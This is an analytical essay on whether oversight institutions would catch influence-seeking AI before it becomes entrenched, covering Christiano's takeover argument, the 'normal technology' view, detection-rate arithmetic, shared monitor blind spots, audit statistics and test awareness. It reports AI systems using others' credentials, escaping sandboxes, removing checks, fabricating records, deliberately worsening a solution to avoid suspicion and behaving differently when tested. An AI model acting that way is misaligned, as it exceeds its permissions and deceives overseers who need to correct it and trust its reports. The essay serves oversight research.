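# Whether oversight institutions would detect influence-seeking AI before it becomes entrenched

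## The two expectations and where they come from

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions over many steps, such as running code, using websites or sending messages. To be useful, it needs much of what a human employee needs, such as accounts, passwords, a budget and someone's trust. Influence-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps resources, access, trust or authority beyond what the assigned task requires. It can be as small as an agent saving a password it doesn't need, or as large as an agent making itself the only way to access a company's payroll.

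Oversight institutions are responsible for noticing influence-seeking by AI systems. Developers have safety and security teams, outside evaluators test models, regulators and courts can demand answers, insurers price the risk, and journalists look for what the others have missed. Researchers disagree about whether these institutions would recognise influence-seeking before a system became entrenched, meaning that those in charge could no longer remove or correct it without losses they were unable or unwilling to accept.

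A system can be entrenched even when it is possible to switch it off, if doing so would be too disruptive. A hospital can always switch off the software that schedules its operating theatres, but it won't if that means closing the theatres for a month. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, grades scenarios on a similar idea called persistence, which is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes two ways in which a delay in fixing a bad system could become permanent. Society may come to depend on the system so much that it cannot function without it, or the system may itself resist being fixed. The hospital example involves dependence but no resistance from the software.

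An official in a city's finance department might volunteer for dull committees, learn the old accounting system that nobody else understands, and recommend grateful juniors for promotion. Most of this is real diligence, and an auditor who checked any one step would find a conscientious employee. Ten years later, a new mayor wants to remove the official and discovers that the city can't issue its budget without them. Some officials like this are caught early, because a colleague complains or the books don't balance. The dispute over AI is about which of these outcomes is more likely, and whether the answer changes when the official is a machine that works faster than its auditors.

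### Christiano's argument

The best-known statement of the worry that recognition would come too late is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thought failure would more probably grow out of a world that already used AI almost everywhere than follow the stock picture of a malicious machine that surprises its creators and overpowers everyone at once. The first half of the essay is about systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure. The second half is about influence-seeking, and its argument has several steps that can be accepted or rejected separately.

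It starts from how training works. Machine learning tries out an enormous number of policies, meaning ways of turning what a system observes into what it does, and keeps refining those that score well on some objective. Because only the score counts, a trait can spread by accompanying high scores, even if it doesn't contribute to them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this by training a toy model in which some actions carried a trait that the reward formula ignored. The trait became more common when it was correlated with good actions and less common when it was correlated with bad ones. The researchers built in the correlation by hand, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show which traits are correlated with reward in real systems.

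Christiano next gives a reason to think influence-seeking would be one of them. A system that understood its situation and sought influence would do its assigned work well, because systems that do good work get deployed and trusted. Its scores would look like those of a system that was only trying to do the job.

Seven years later, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a related claim by asking whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the team trained copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader and the developers wanted different things. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership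 preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding job that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late snapshot from the training of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

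This supports the claim that a model can score well for reasons that can't be seen from the score, and it suggests that more training widened the gap. It is weaker evidence for influence-seeking, because the snapshots came from a run without safety training and the team's definition covers both models that treat approval as the goal and models that seek approval to gain something later. Only the second kind fits Christiano's description. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

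In 2019, Christiano's answer to how often training would produce influence-seekers was "I don't know", and he gave reasons on both sides. Many different goals make influence useful, whereas the goal a developer has in mind is a narrow target, so a blind search might find influence-seeking more often. But training makes small changes to policies that already work, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too unsophisticated to benefit from seeking influence. He doubted that this would protect us indefinitely, because once a system is capable enough, a slight increase in influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would emerge by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would emerge nearly every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it. In the discussion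 under the essay, he added that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, told a workshop audience that he put the probability of outcomes of this kind at "tens of percent".

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a method for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. Such measurements could eventually replace some of the guesswork about which traits training produces by default.

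After such a system leaves training, Christiano wrote, it would at first gain influence mostly by being useful and looking innocuous. It might earn money for its owners, or give policy advice good enough that people keep asking for it. The finance official is a close match, and Christiano listed corrupt bureaucrats alongside living organisms and growth-obsessed companies as patterns that expand unless something holds them back. When a Vox article took "influence" to mean only persuasiveness, he replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant.

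Christiano compared the means of suppressing influence-seeking AI to immune systems and argued that they work only while the suppressor understands more than the system it is suppressing. If an institution gives more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to get responsibility. Human overseers would eventually need automated help to keep up, and the automated helpers would be trained in a similar way and face the same pressure. Most of the disagreement about detection is over this last step, because it implies that adding more oversight of the same kind may not help.

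The last step is about warnings, and Christiano expected some. He imagined an automated company that takes the money and runs, or a law-enforcement system that starts seizing resources when someone tries to decommission it. People would broadly understand the danger, but its size would be hard to pin down and the remedies expensive. A serious response might therefore have to wait for a warning shot, a visible and survivable failure that shows a larger danger. If institutions were good at catching small failures, there might be no medium-sized ones to serve as warning shots. In the 2023 talk, Christiano explained how this could happen. Suppose an agent wrecks a server and its developers train it not to do that again. It may learn to behave, or it may learn to avoid the kinds of misbehaviour that people detect. Either lesson would end the server-wrecking, and he said he could not tell which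 one the agent would learn.

In his account, society then reaches a point where it could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together, and influence-seeking systems would have less reason to keep cooperating. This might become apparent through a war or a major cyberattack, or more quietly, as when a general gives an order and nothing happens.

The researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments to *What failure looks like* that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, and so would police one another. He pointed out that every head of government could in theory launch a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make it likely. Another commenter replied that coordinated plans are not always necessary, citing China's warlord era, when many commanders broke away at around the same time. Ngo later suggested that joint action looks difficult if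 each system has about as much power as a company has today, and fairly easy if each has as much as a country, which seems right. But his objection is about the final collapse, and does less to show that anyone would have noticed the systems gaining influence beforehand.

### The case for normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. "Normal" is a slightly misleading word, since they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that AI will transform society over decades, as those technologies did, and that people can keep control of it with institutions much like the ones they already have.

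A new capability takes time to have effects because someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Although electric dynamos were widely used, they didn't show up in productivity figures until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories first. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same pattern in an August 2024 survey, in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects to take decades rather than months or years.

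Detection depends on what people can do with this time. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the usual fear into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems power, and power leads to loss of control. They say that people who fear superintelligence have mostly given up on preventing the first step and try instead to make powerful systems benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would work on the first step, because people decide what a system is allowed to access, however capable it is.

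Many of the tools for oversight already exist in other fields. Auditors can assess a system before release and at intervals afterwards, and monitors can watch it while it runs. Circuit breakers can halt it when it crosses a set threshold, as stock exchanges learned to do after the Flash Crash of 2010. Computer security offers the rule of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires. This rule is well suited to catching a system that seeks influence through access, because if its permissions are set correctly, its attempts to get more will leave a trace. The rule helps less against a system that accumulates trust, because access logs don't record whether managers read reports before signing them.

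Narayanan and Kapoor note that leading models already show some deceptive behaviour, but they see this as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, rather than a time bomb. It is to be dealt with in development and throughout deployment, and they think defenders have the better position. Developers can examine a model's internals, which a bank cannot do with an employee's mind, although they concede that the value of this depends on how the model is built and how much work goes into interpreting it. Defenders can also use AI to look for deception, so progress in AI improves detection as well as the systems being checked. A deceptive agent would have to get past these technical defences and the controls that institutions already place around important decisions, from financial controls to safety regulation. It would also have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone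 trusted it with more.

Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), separated this safety argument from the economic one. A reader can accept that AI will spread slowly and still doubt that it will be easy to control, or the reverse. They were confident that AI could be kept in check without first making its goals match ours, and thought that doing so would not be particularly hard or require a scientific breakthrough. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI systems became able to improve themselves.

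The original essay also contains some cases that are awkward for its own position. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, an error that checks before release had failed to catch. The essay also says that harm from social media is extremely hard to attribute to a product, that regulators have been slow, and that some uses of AI will probably resemble social media more than aviation. It excludes military AI, which Christiano considered the central example.

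Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk. They mean that we don't know whether the risk's true size is zero but could find out by research, and it could still turn out to be large. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it was not, and the 2% reflected the astronomers' ignorance, which further observation removed. By contrast, an analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is mostly expressing uncertainty about a future that is still open, which further observation cannot settle now.

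### Where they part

On that definition, the two sides are closer than their reputations suggest. When Christiano says "I don't know," he too is admitting ignorance that research might remedy. In both accounts, AI spreads through the economy over years before anything irreversible happens, although Christiano thought this less likely the faster AI progressed. Both also assume that institutions do their jobs. In Christiano's version, institutions get no larger warning partly because they handle small failures successfully.

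They also agree that deception occurs. Højmark and colleagues' examples include one from Anthropic's own documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, and it handed in a deliberately worsened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Those who expect oversight to work can point out that the developer discovered this and published it, while those who doubt it can point out that the model was already adjusting its work to what a checker would notice.

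The two expectations differ on whether AI systems become more visible to overseers as they gain influence. Narayanan and Kapoor think they do, and that this more or less follows from how systems gain influence. People grant it, they have reasons to check a system first, and their checks get stricter as the stakes rise. On Christiano's argument, the reverse is possible. The systems that gain the most influence may be the ones best at passing checks, and each grant of responsibility may leave the people in charge less able to judge the next one.

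Much of this depends on who is on each side of the contest. Narayanan and Kapoor compare an AI system with people who have their own AI tools, and doubt the system would be meaningfully more capable than such a team. If they are right, the overseer keeps the advantage in understanding that Christiano considers necessary. But the team is weaker than it looks, and may not know it, if its tools share the faults of the system they are supposed to monitor.

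The asteroid comparison runs into the same difficulty. An asteroid follows the same orbit whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI system might behave well because it expects to be tested. Clean test results could therefore mean either that the system is safe or that it is good at tests. The late-detection worry can still be tested. Christiano himself said in the 2023 talk that if the problem was real, there would probably be clear experimental evidence in advance, though people might need some imagination to get from a laboratory demonstration to the danger outside. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor point to agents that broke their restrictions that year. They stress that this behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, whereas Christiano worries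 about agents that hide them well.

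## Comparing the time to detection with the time to entrenchment

Oversight institutions need time to discover and stop influence-seeking by an AI system, which may become harder to remove in the meantime. Whether they act soon enough depends on how long each process takes. Even a quick institution can fail if the system becomes entrenched within weeks, while a slow one can succeed if entrenchment takes years.

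### Five delays

Suppose an AI agent running a company's payroll creates a second administrator account for itself, which the job doesn't require. Before the company can correct this, the act has to leave a record, such as a line in an access log. A person or monitoring software has to flag that line among many thousands. An engineer then has to understand what it means, which is hard because a spare account looks like a sensible precaution. The engineer has to report it to someone with the authority to restrict the agent. That person then has to close the account, find out what the agent did with it, and keep paying the staff in the meantime.

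The delays in recording, noticing, understanding and reporting make up the detection lag, which runs from the AI's first influence-seeking act until someone able to respond understands what it was. Oversight succeeds if the detection lag plus the delay in acting is shorter than the time to entrenchment.

A step can also fail completely, in which case speed at the other steps doesn't help. If the log doesn't cover new accounts, even an excellent analyst will never see this one. Computer security offers a rough example of how detection can get faster without covering more. According to figures collected by the AI research group EleutherAI, the time organisations took to detect intruders in their networks fell from about 205 days to about 11, while the share of intrusions they discovered themselves stayed near 43% for a decade. Some of the speedup may come from criminals who reveal their break-ins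 by demanding a ransom. An influence-seeking agent would have no such reason to reveal itself.

### What makes a system hard to remove

In the payroll agent's first month, the company could go back to its old software in an afternoon. Two years later, the company might have a contract with a pension provider that expects data in the agent's format. The clerks who understood the old software may have left, and the managers may like the agent and argue for keeping it. This can happen without anyone, including the agent, doing anything wrong. But an influence-seeking agent could speed it up, for instance by offering to take over the clerks' remaining tasks.

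The British historian of science David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Collingridge had in mind technologies such as nuclear power and the car, which don't change their behaviour when inspected. An influence-seeking AI can worsen his dilemma by concealing what it is doing, which prolongs the period of ignorance, or by making itself indispensable, which shortens the period of easy control.

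*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its bleakest version suggests. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began cleaning them up, but they did largely catch up. The article counts this as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Whether AI would leave regulators a similar chance to catch up is disputed, so the history of pollution control is less reassuring here.

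Nuclear power and aviation are more encouraging precedents. Nobody could calculate their risks well in advance, but it was possible to control them because competent organisations managed a fairly small number of sites or standard designs. The most capable AI models also run on the servers of a few companies. However, the article lists diffuse, expansive and loosely defined technologies among the hardest to manage, and AI fits that description too.

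Collingridge's remedies included keeping options open and managing entrenchment directly. The payroll company could keep its old software working and retain two clerks who know how to use it. This would allow a slower detector to succeed, though it would not speed up detection.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it remained the default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. Thousands of people protested within hours, and within days OpenAI restored it as an option for paying users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after first trying to remove it.

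*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described a personal attachment to it. One creative professional called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common dependence or attachment was among users. Still, OpenAI (2026) attributed the reversal to only a subset of paying customers, who wanted more time to move their work elsewhere and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

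GPT-4o gained defenders by being pleasant and useful for a long time, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it was seeking influence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. An influence-seeking system could benefit from the same loyalty, and an overseer would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

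Users' loyalty to GPT-4o delayed its removal but did not prevent it. Wu argues that a substitute works only if people can carry their habits over to it, and OpenAI spent the extra months making its newer models warmer and easier to customise. By January 2026 only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day, although by then they had to seek it out. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

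OpenAI could wait because it was replacing an old product rather than removing a dangerous one. It might have resisted pressure in an emergency. In April 2025 it had rolled back a new update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but users had had little time to come to rely on that update.

### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). Anthropic announced that it would have to disable both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality,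 and it withdrew the models within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nineteen days, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a single letter led to its removal in one evening. But the models had been available for only a few days, nobody had yet dismissed the clerks who could do the work without them, and Anthropic's other models kept running. The episode shows that removal is easy early on, as Collingridge would have expected, but not whether the same letter would work after two years of dependence.

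The order also concerned cyberattacks, not influence-seeking. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against helping with such attacks. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the discovery was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the bypass had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government acted while the two sides still disagreed about what the evidence meant.

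So an institution can act before it understands the problem. This shortens the total delay but makes mistakes more likely. Rozenshtein notes that a prolonged ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, and an official considering a second order on subtler evidence would have to weigh that risk. Outsiders also can't tell what evidence would be enough. Conner (2026) reported in October, in the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions*, that the administration still hadn't published its framework for advanced models or made clear which ones it covers.

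Even a prompt order works only on models that run on their developer's servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run it. A company can delete its own copy, but no one can recall all the others. Such models are widely used. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the leading Chinese models are downloadable and that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 through OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests to AI models.

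### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how much depends on whether behaviour becomes easier or harder to detect as a system gains influence. Suppose a system's influence doubles every three months, and the system becomes entrenched at about 1,000 times its starting influence. That takes ten doublings (a factor of 1,024), or 30 months.

The detection rate is the chance per month that someone finds behaviour that has so far gone undetected. A rate of 0.1 a month adds up to 3 over 30 months, which can't be a probability, because each month's chance applies only to cases that the earlier months missed. The formula that allows for this is:

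chance of detection = 1 − exp(−total detection rate)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the total is the monthly rate added up over the whole period. A total of 3 gives a 95% chance. The table compares this with two other assumptions.

| Detection rate | Total over 30 months | Chance of detection within 12 months | Chance of detection within 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1 a month | 3.0 | 70% | 95% |
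| Starts at 0.1 and halves every 6 months | 0.84 | 48% | 57% |
| Starts at 0.01 and doubles every 3 months, in step with influence | 44 | 48% | over 99.9% |

The constant rate would suit random inspections that the system never learns to avoid. It is a baseline that neither side is committed to.

The detection rate that grows with influence represents the normal-technology view, in which checks get stricter as the stakes rise. Although this rate starts at a tenth of the others, it gives a 50% chance of detection within about 12 months. By then, the system has about 17 times its starting influence, which is less than 2% of what it needs for entrenchment.

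The falling rate represents the late-detection worry, in which overseers become less able to detect the system as it gains influence. In this version, 43% of cases reach entrenchment undetected. Even if entrenchment never came, the chance of detection would rise only from 57% to 58%.

The detection rate can fall over time even if no individual system becomes better at hiding. If some cases are easy to find and others are hard, investigators will find the easy ones first, and the average rate for the remaining cases will be lower.

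After 12 months, the rising and falling rates have produced the same chance of detection. A regulator who knew only that about half the cases had come to light in the first year couldn't tell which assumption was right. But by then the detection rate for the remaining cases would be 0.16 a month if the rate were rising and 0.025 if it were falling. The trend in the detection rate is therefore more informative than the total found, but it is hard to measure because nobody knows how many cases remain undetected.

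Faster growth in influence also reduces detection more if the detection rate is constant than if it rises with influence. If influence doubled every month, entrenchment would come after ten months, and a constant rate of 0.1 per month would catch 63% of cases instead of 95%. A rate that kept pace with influence would still catch nearly all of them. People who expect oversight to tighten automatically as systems gain power therefore have less reason to fear rapid progress than people who expect oversight to stay the same.

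These figures cover only the time until someone finds the behaviour. If reporting it and acting on it take another six months, about as long as OpenAI needed to retire GPT-4o permanently, someone has to find it by month 24. The chance of finding it in time then falls from 95% to 91% at the constant rate, but only from 57% to 56% at the falling rate, because most of those detections happen early. The system's influence would quadruple during those six months.

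### When safeguards miss the same thing

The example assumes that at least one safeguard monitors the behaviour in question. Suppose there is a 20% chance that none does. For instance, the payroll company might have several tools that read access logs, while the agent gains its influence by becoming the only one who understands the tax rules. This shared blind spot limits the chance of detection to 80%, however many similar tools the company buys.

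Suppose all the tools miss the same 20% of cases, and each has an independent 50% chance of catching any other case. One tool then gives a 40% chance of detection overall, three give 70%, and ten give just under 80%. An eleventh tool of the same kind would add almost nothing, but a different safeguard that caught half of the cases in the blind spot would raise the chance to about 90%.

An influence-seeking system that goes undetected for a long time is increasingly likely to be in a blind spot. Suppose the safeguards detect any behaviour they look for at a constant rate of 0.1 per month, and the system has a 20% chance of being in a blind spot at the start. After 30 months without detection, that chance has risen to about 83%. The better the safeguards are at finding what they look for, the more likely it is that a system they have missed is in a blind spot.

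*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines the same problem in methods for making AI systems behave well. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail under the same conditions, they will fail together 10% of the time, and using all ten will give no more protection than using one.

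In a comparison of seven safety methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, three of the cheapest methods shared almost all of their weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another on ratings from an AI system, and the third on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. All three fit into the usual way of training models, can fail if a system learns early to feign good behaviour, and rely on work being easier to check than to do. The two methods vulnerable to the fewest of the seven conditions were also the most likely to be costly or to produce less capable systems, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to choose the methods that share weaknesses.

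Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by argument rather than experiment, and call them exploratory. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether one method, in which people divide hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, is vulnerable to deception. They also set aside monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, the main means of detecting influence-seeking, though they consider these different enough from training methods to be promising extra layers. The arithmetic applies to detection as well, but their table doesn't show how much a monitor, an audit and a regulator overlap.

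### EleutherAI's model of the contest

The worked example requires choosing in advance how the detection rate will change. EleutherAI's 2026 mathematical model, written mainly by David Johnston, instead derives the change from a contest between monitoring and evasion as AI systems take over more of the work of building AI.

The model divides that AI work into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, and uncooperative work, which makes the next generation harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative behaviour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, but the model has no leakage in the other direction.

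Developers and cooperative systems find and fix some of the uncooperative behaviour. The share their methods cover is m / (m + e), where m is the stock of monitors, audits and fixes, and e is the stock of ways for misbehaviour to escape them. Whenever automation expands, e grows because larger and stranger operations are harder to watch, and it grows faster if uncooperative systems work on evasion.

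Johnston based the starting point on developers' figures on deception and sabotage, which suggested that about 2.5% of behaviour was observably uncooperative. He assumed that monitoring covers half of the total, which puts the true figure at 5%. The central version also assumes that leakage is about 6%, that neither pool has an advantage in reproducing itself, and that uncooperative work is twice as productive at evasion as cooperative work is at monitoring. Known kinds of misbehaviour halve roughly every four months, a rate estimated from Anthropic's published audits.

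Under these assumptions, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. When it varied the uncertain assumptions at random, 35% of the runs stayed below the threshold. The central version would also stay below it with roughly three times as much monitoring, or if developers fixed known problems about six times as fast. But even if they fixed known problems extremely fast, the share could only fall to about 8%, because developers can't fix problems that no one has observed.

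The time available varied widely between runs. In the central version, the share crossed 10% about 1.4 years after AI systems began to contribute as much to AI development as people did. Among the runs that ended above 20%, the fastest quarter crossed 20% within about five months of that point, and the slowest quarter took more than three years.

The results on warning signs are more encouraging. Observed misbehaviour usually rises with the true amount, because uncooperative systems need time to learn to evade the monitors. A sudden deterioration therefore tends to produce a temporary rise in observed misbehaviour. The chance of staying below the line rises from 35% to 60% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI contributes as much to development as people do, and falls to 29% if it is higher.

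A good record never proves that things are going well. For every good run, there was a bad run whose observed rate of misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely. An observed rate of about 2.5% could mean that monitors are catching half of a small problem, or about 7% of a problem affecting nearly 40% of behaviour, although EleutherAI considers coverage that poor implausible today.

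In EleutherAI's model, gradual deterioration gives institutions more time to respond, but it is also the kind of deterioration they are most likely to miss. This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's view that slow change favours the overseers.

The numbers depend on assumptions that may be badly wrong. The model treats all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which EleutherAI acknowledges is not true today. If only a tenth of it reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5%. EleutherAI gave evasion a twofold advantage without a strong reason for that figure or for ruling out a tenfold advantage. Allowing conditions to fluctuate over time reduced the share of good runs from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and kind of fluctuation.

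The model also holds policy fixed, so nobody in it responds to a growing problem by spending more on safety. This leaves out much of what the normal-technology view relies on. The figures behind the model measure deception and sabotage in general, which often involve no gain in influence.

EleutherAI proposes a way to replace some of the guesswork. Developers could preserve old models, along with records of how they were used, and test them again with newer audits to measure how much the original audits missed. Anthropic's published results already suggest that older audits miss problems, because the same model tends to score worse on newer ones. The disadvantage is the delay, since auditors can make this measurement only after someone has built a better audit.

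## What audits and tests before release can rule out

An audit before release, meaning a search for tendencies the developer didn't intend, can catch influence-seeking while the system is still easy to change or withdraw, because nobody depends on it yet. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats such audits as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring systems in use and investigating incidents.

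### What an auditor can examine

Suppose an auditor has two weeks with the payroll agent before any company installs it. The auditor can put the agent in charge of a mock company's payroll and see whether it creates a second administrator account. A behavioural test like this can give direct evidence that an agent takes access it doesn't need, but only in the situations the auditor thought to build. An auditor would find it hard to reproduce in two weeks the influence an agent gains from two years of good service. *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI's December 2026 account of its methods, lists longer interactions among the areas where OpenAI is still trying to widen its tests.

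The auditor can also read the reasoning that advanced models write out before they act. This might reveal whether an agent created a spare account as a backup or to keep its access after its dismissal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the most advanced models in early 2026 relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and concluded that monitoring this reasoning was therefore likely to work (*Progress Report*, 2026). By December, UK AISI was less optimistic because its tests before release indicated that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

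Interpretability tools, which measure activity inside a model's network, could help when the written reasoning is incomplete. They might show that the agent is treating a job as a test even though it hasn't written that.

An auditor could use training records to check whether the agent created spare accounts more often as training went on, and records of internal use to check whether the developer's own engineers had already encountered this behavior. But neither would necessarily show that those engineers had stopped reading the agent's reports before approving them, which the auditor would have to learn from the staff. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

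### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose the auditor runs the agent on 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and sees no influence-seeking at all. If the true rate is p per task, the chance of such a clean result is:

chance of no cases = (1 − p)^3000

If a model sought influence in 1 of every 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing no influence-seeking in 3,000 independent test runs would be just under 5%. An auditor who sees none in that many runs can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

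If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a day, a rate at that limit, 1 in 1,000, would produce 10,000 cases a day. The true number might be zero, but the test can't distinguish between the two. To lower the limit to one case a day, the auditor would need about 30 million clean runs.

The test rules out common misbehaviour. If the agent sought influence in 1 task out of 100, the chance of missing it in 3,000 runs would be less than one in a trillion. But if it did so in 1 task out of 10,000, the auditor would miss it about 74% of the time.

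How much this matters depends on what the rare cases are. A single hidden administrator account at a bank might do lasting damage, even though ten thousand unnecessarily saved passwords would only be a nuisance. The cases may also be concentrated in one kind of situation. For example, an agent might behave well until it controls a company's only payroll account, and then seek influence every time. If only 1 task in 10,000 gives it that control, a random sample of 3,000 tasks will probably include no such task.

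Auditors also search deliberately for bad behaviour. OpenAI gives AI auditors a large amount of computing power to alter tasks, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a job, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can find behaviour that a random sample would almost certainly miss. But when it finds nothing, auditors have no formula for calculating, from the amount of searching, an upper limit on how often the behaviour happens in use.

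### When a model recognises the test

The rule of three also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it doesn't, 3,000 clean runs show only how it behaves in tests, and more runs would just measure that behavior more precisely.

Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that an agent is not supposed to leave. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But the new model also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.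 When UK AISI tested a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

The drop from 39% to 3.1% could mean that Anthropic has trained a model that behaves better, or one that more often suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a second measurement from Anthropic's documentation that provides some evidence on this. Anthropic used interpretability tools to estimate how often a model treated an audit as a test and let that affect a substantive choice.

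| Model | Sandbox scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were almost equally affected by test awareness, but Mythos 5.1 broke out more than six times as often. This suggests that test awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement. The evidence is indirect, because the two measures come from different tests and the sandbox may have made some models more suspicious than others. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

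In a study published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real sessions.

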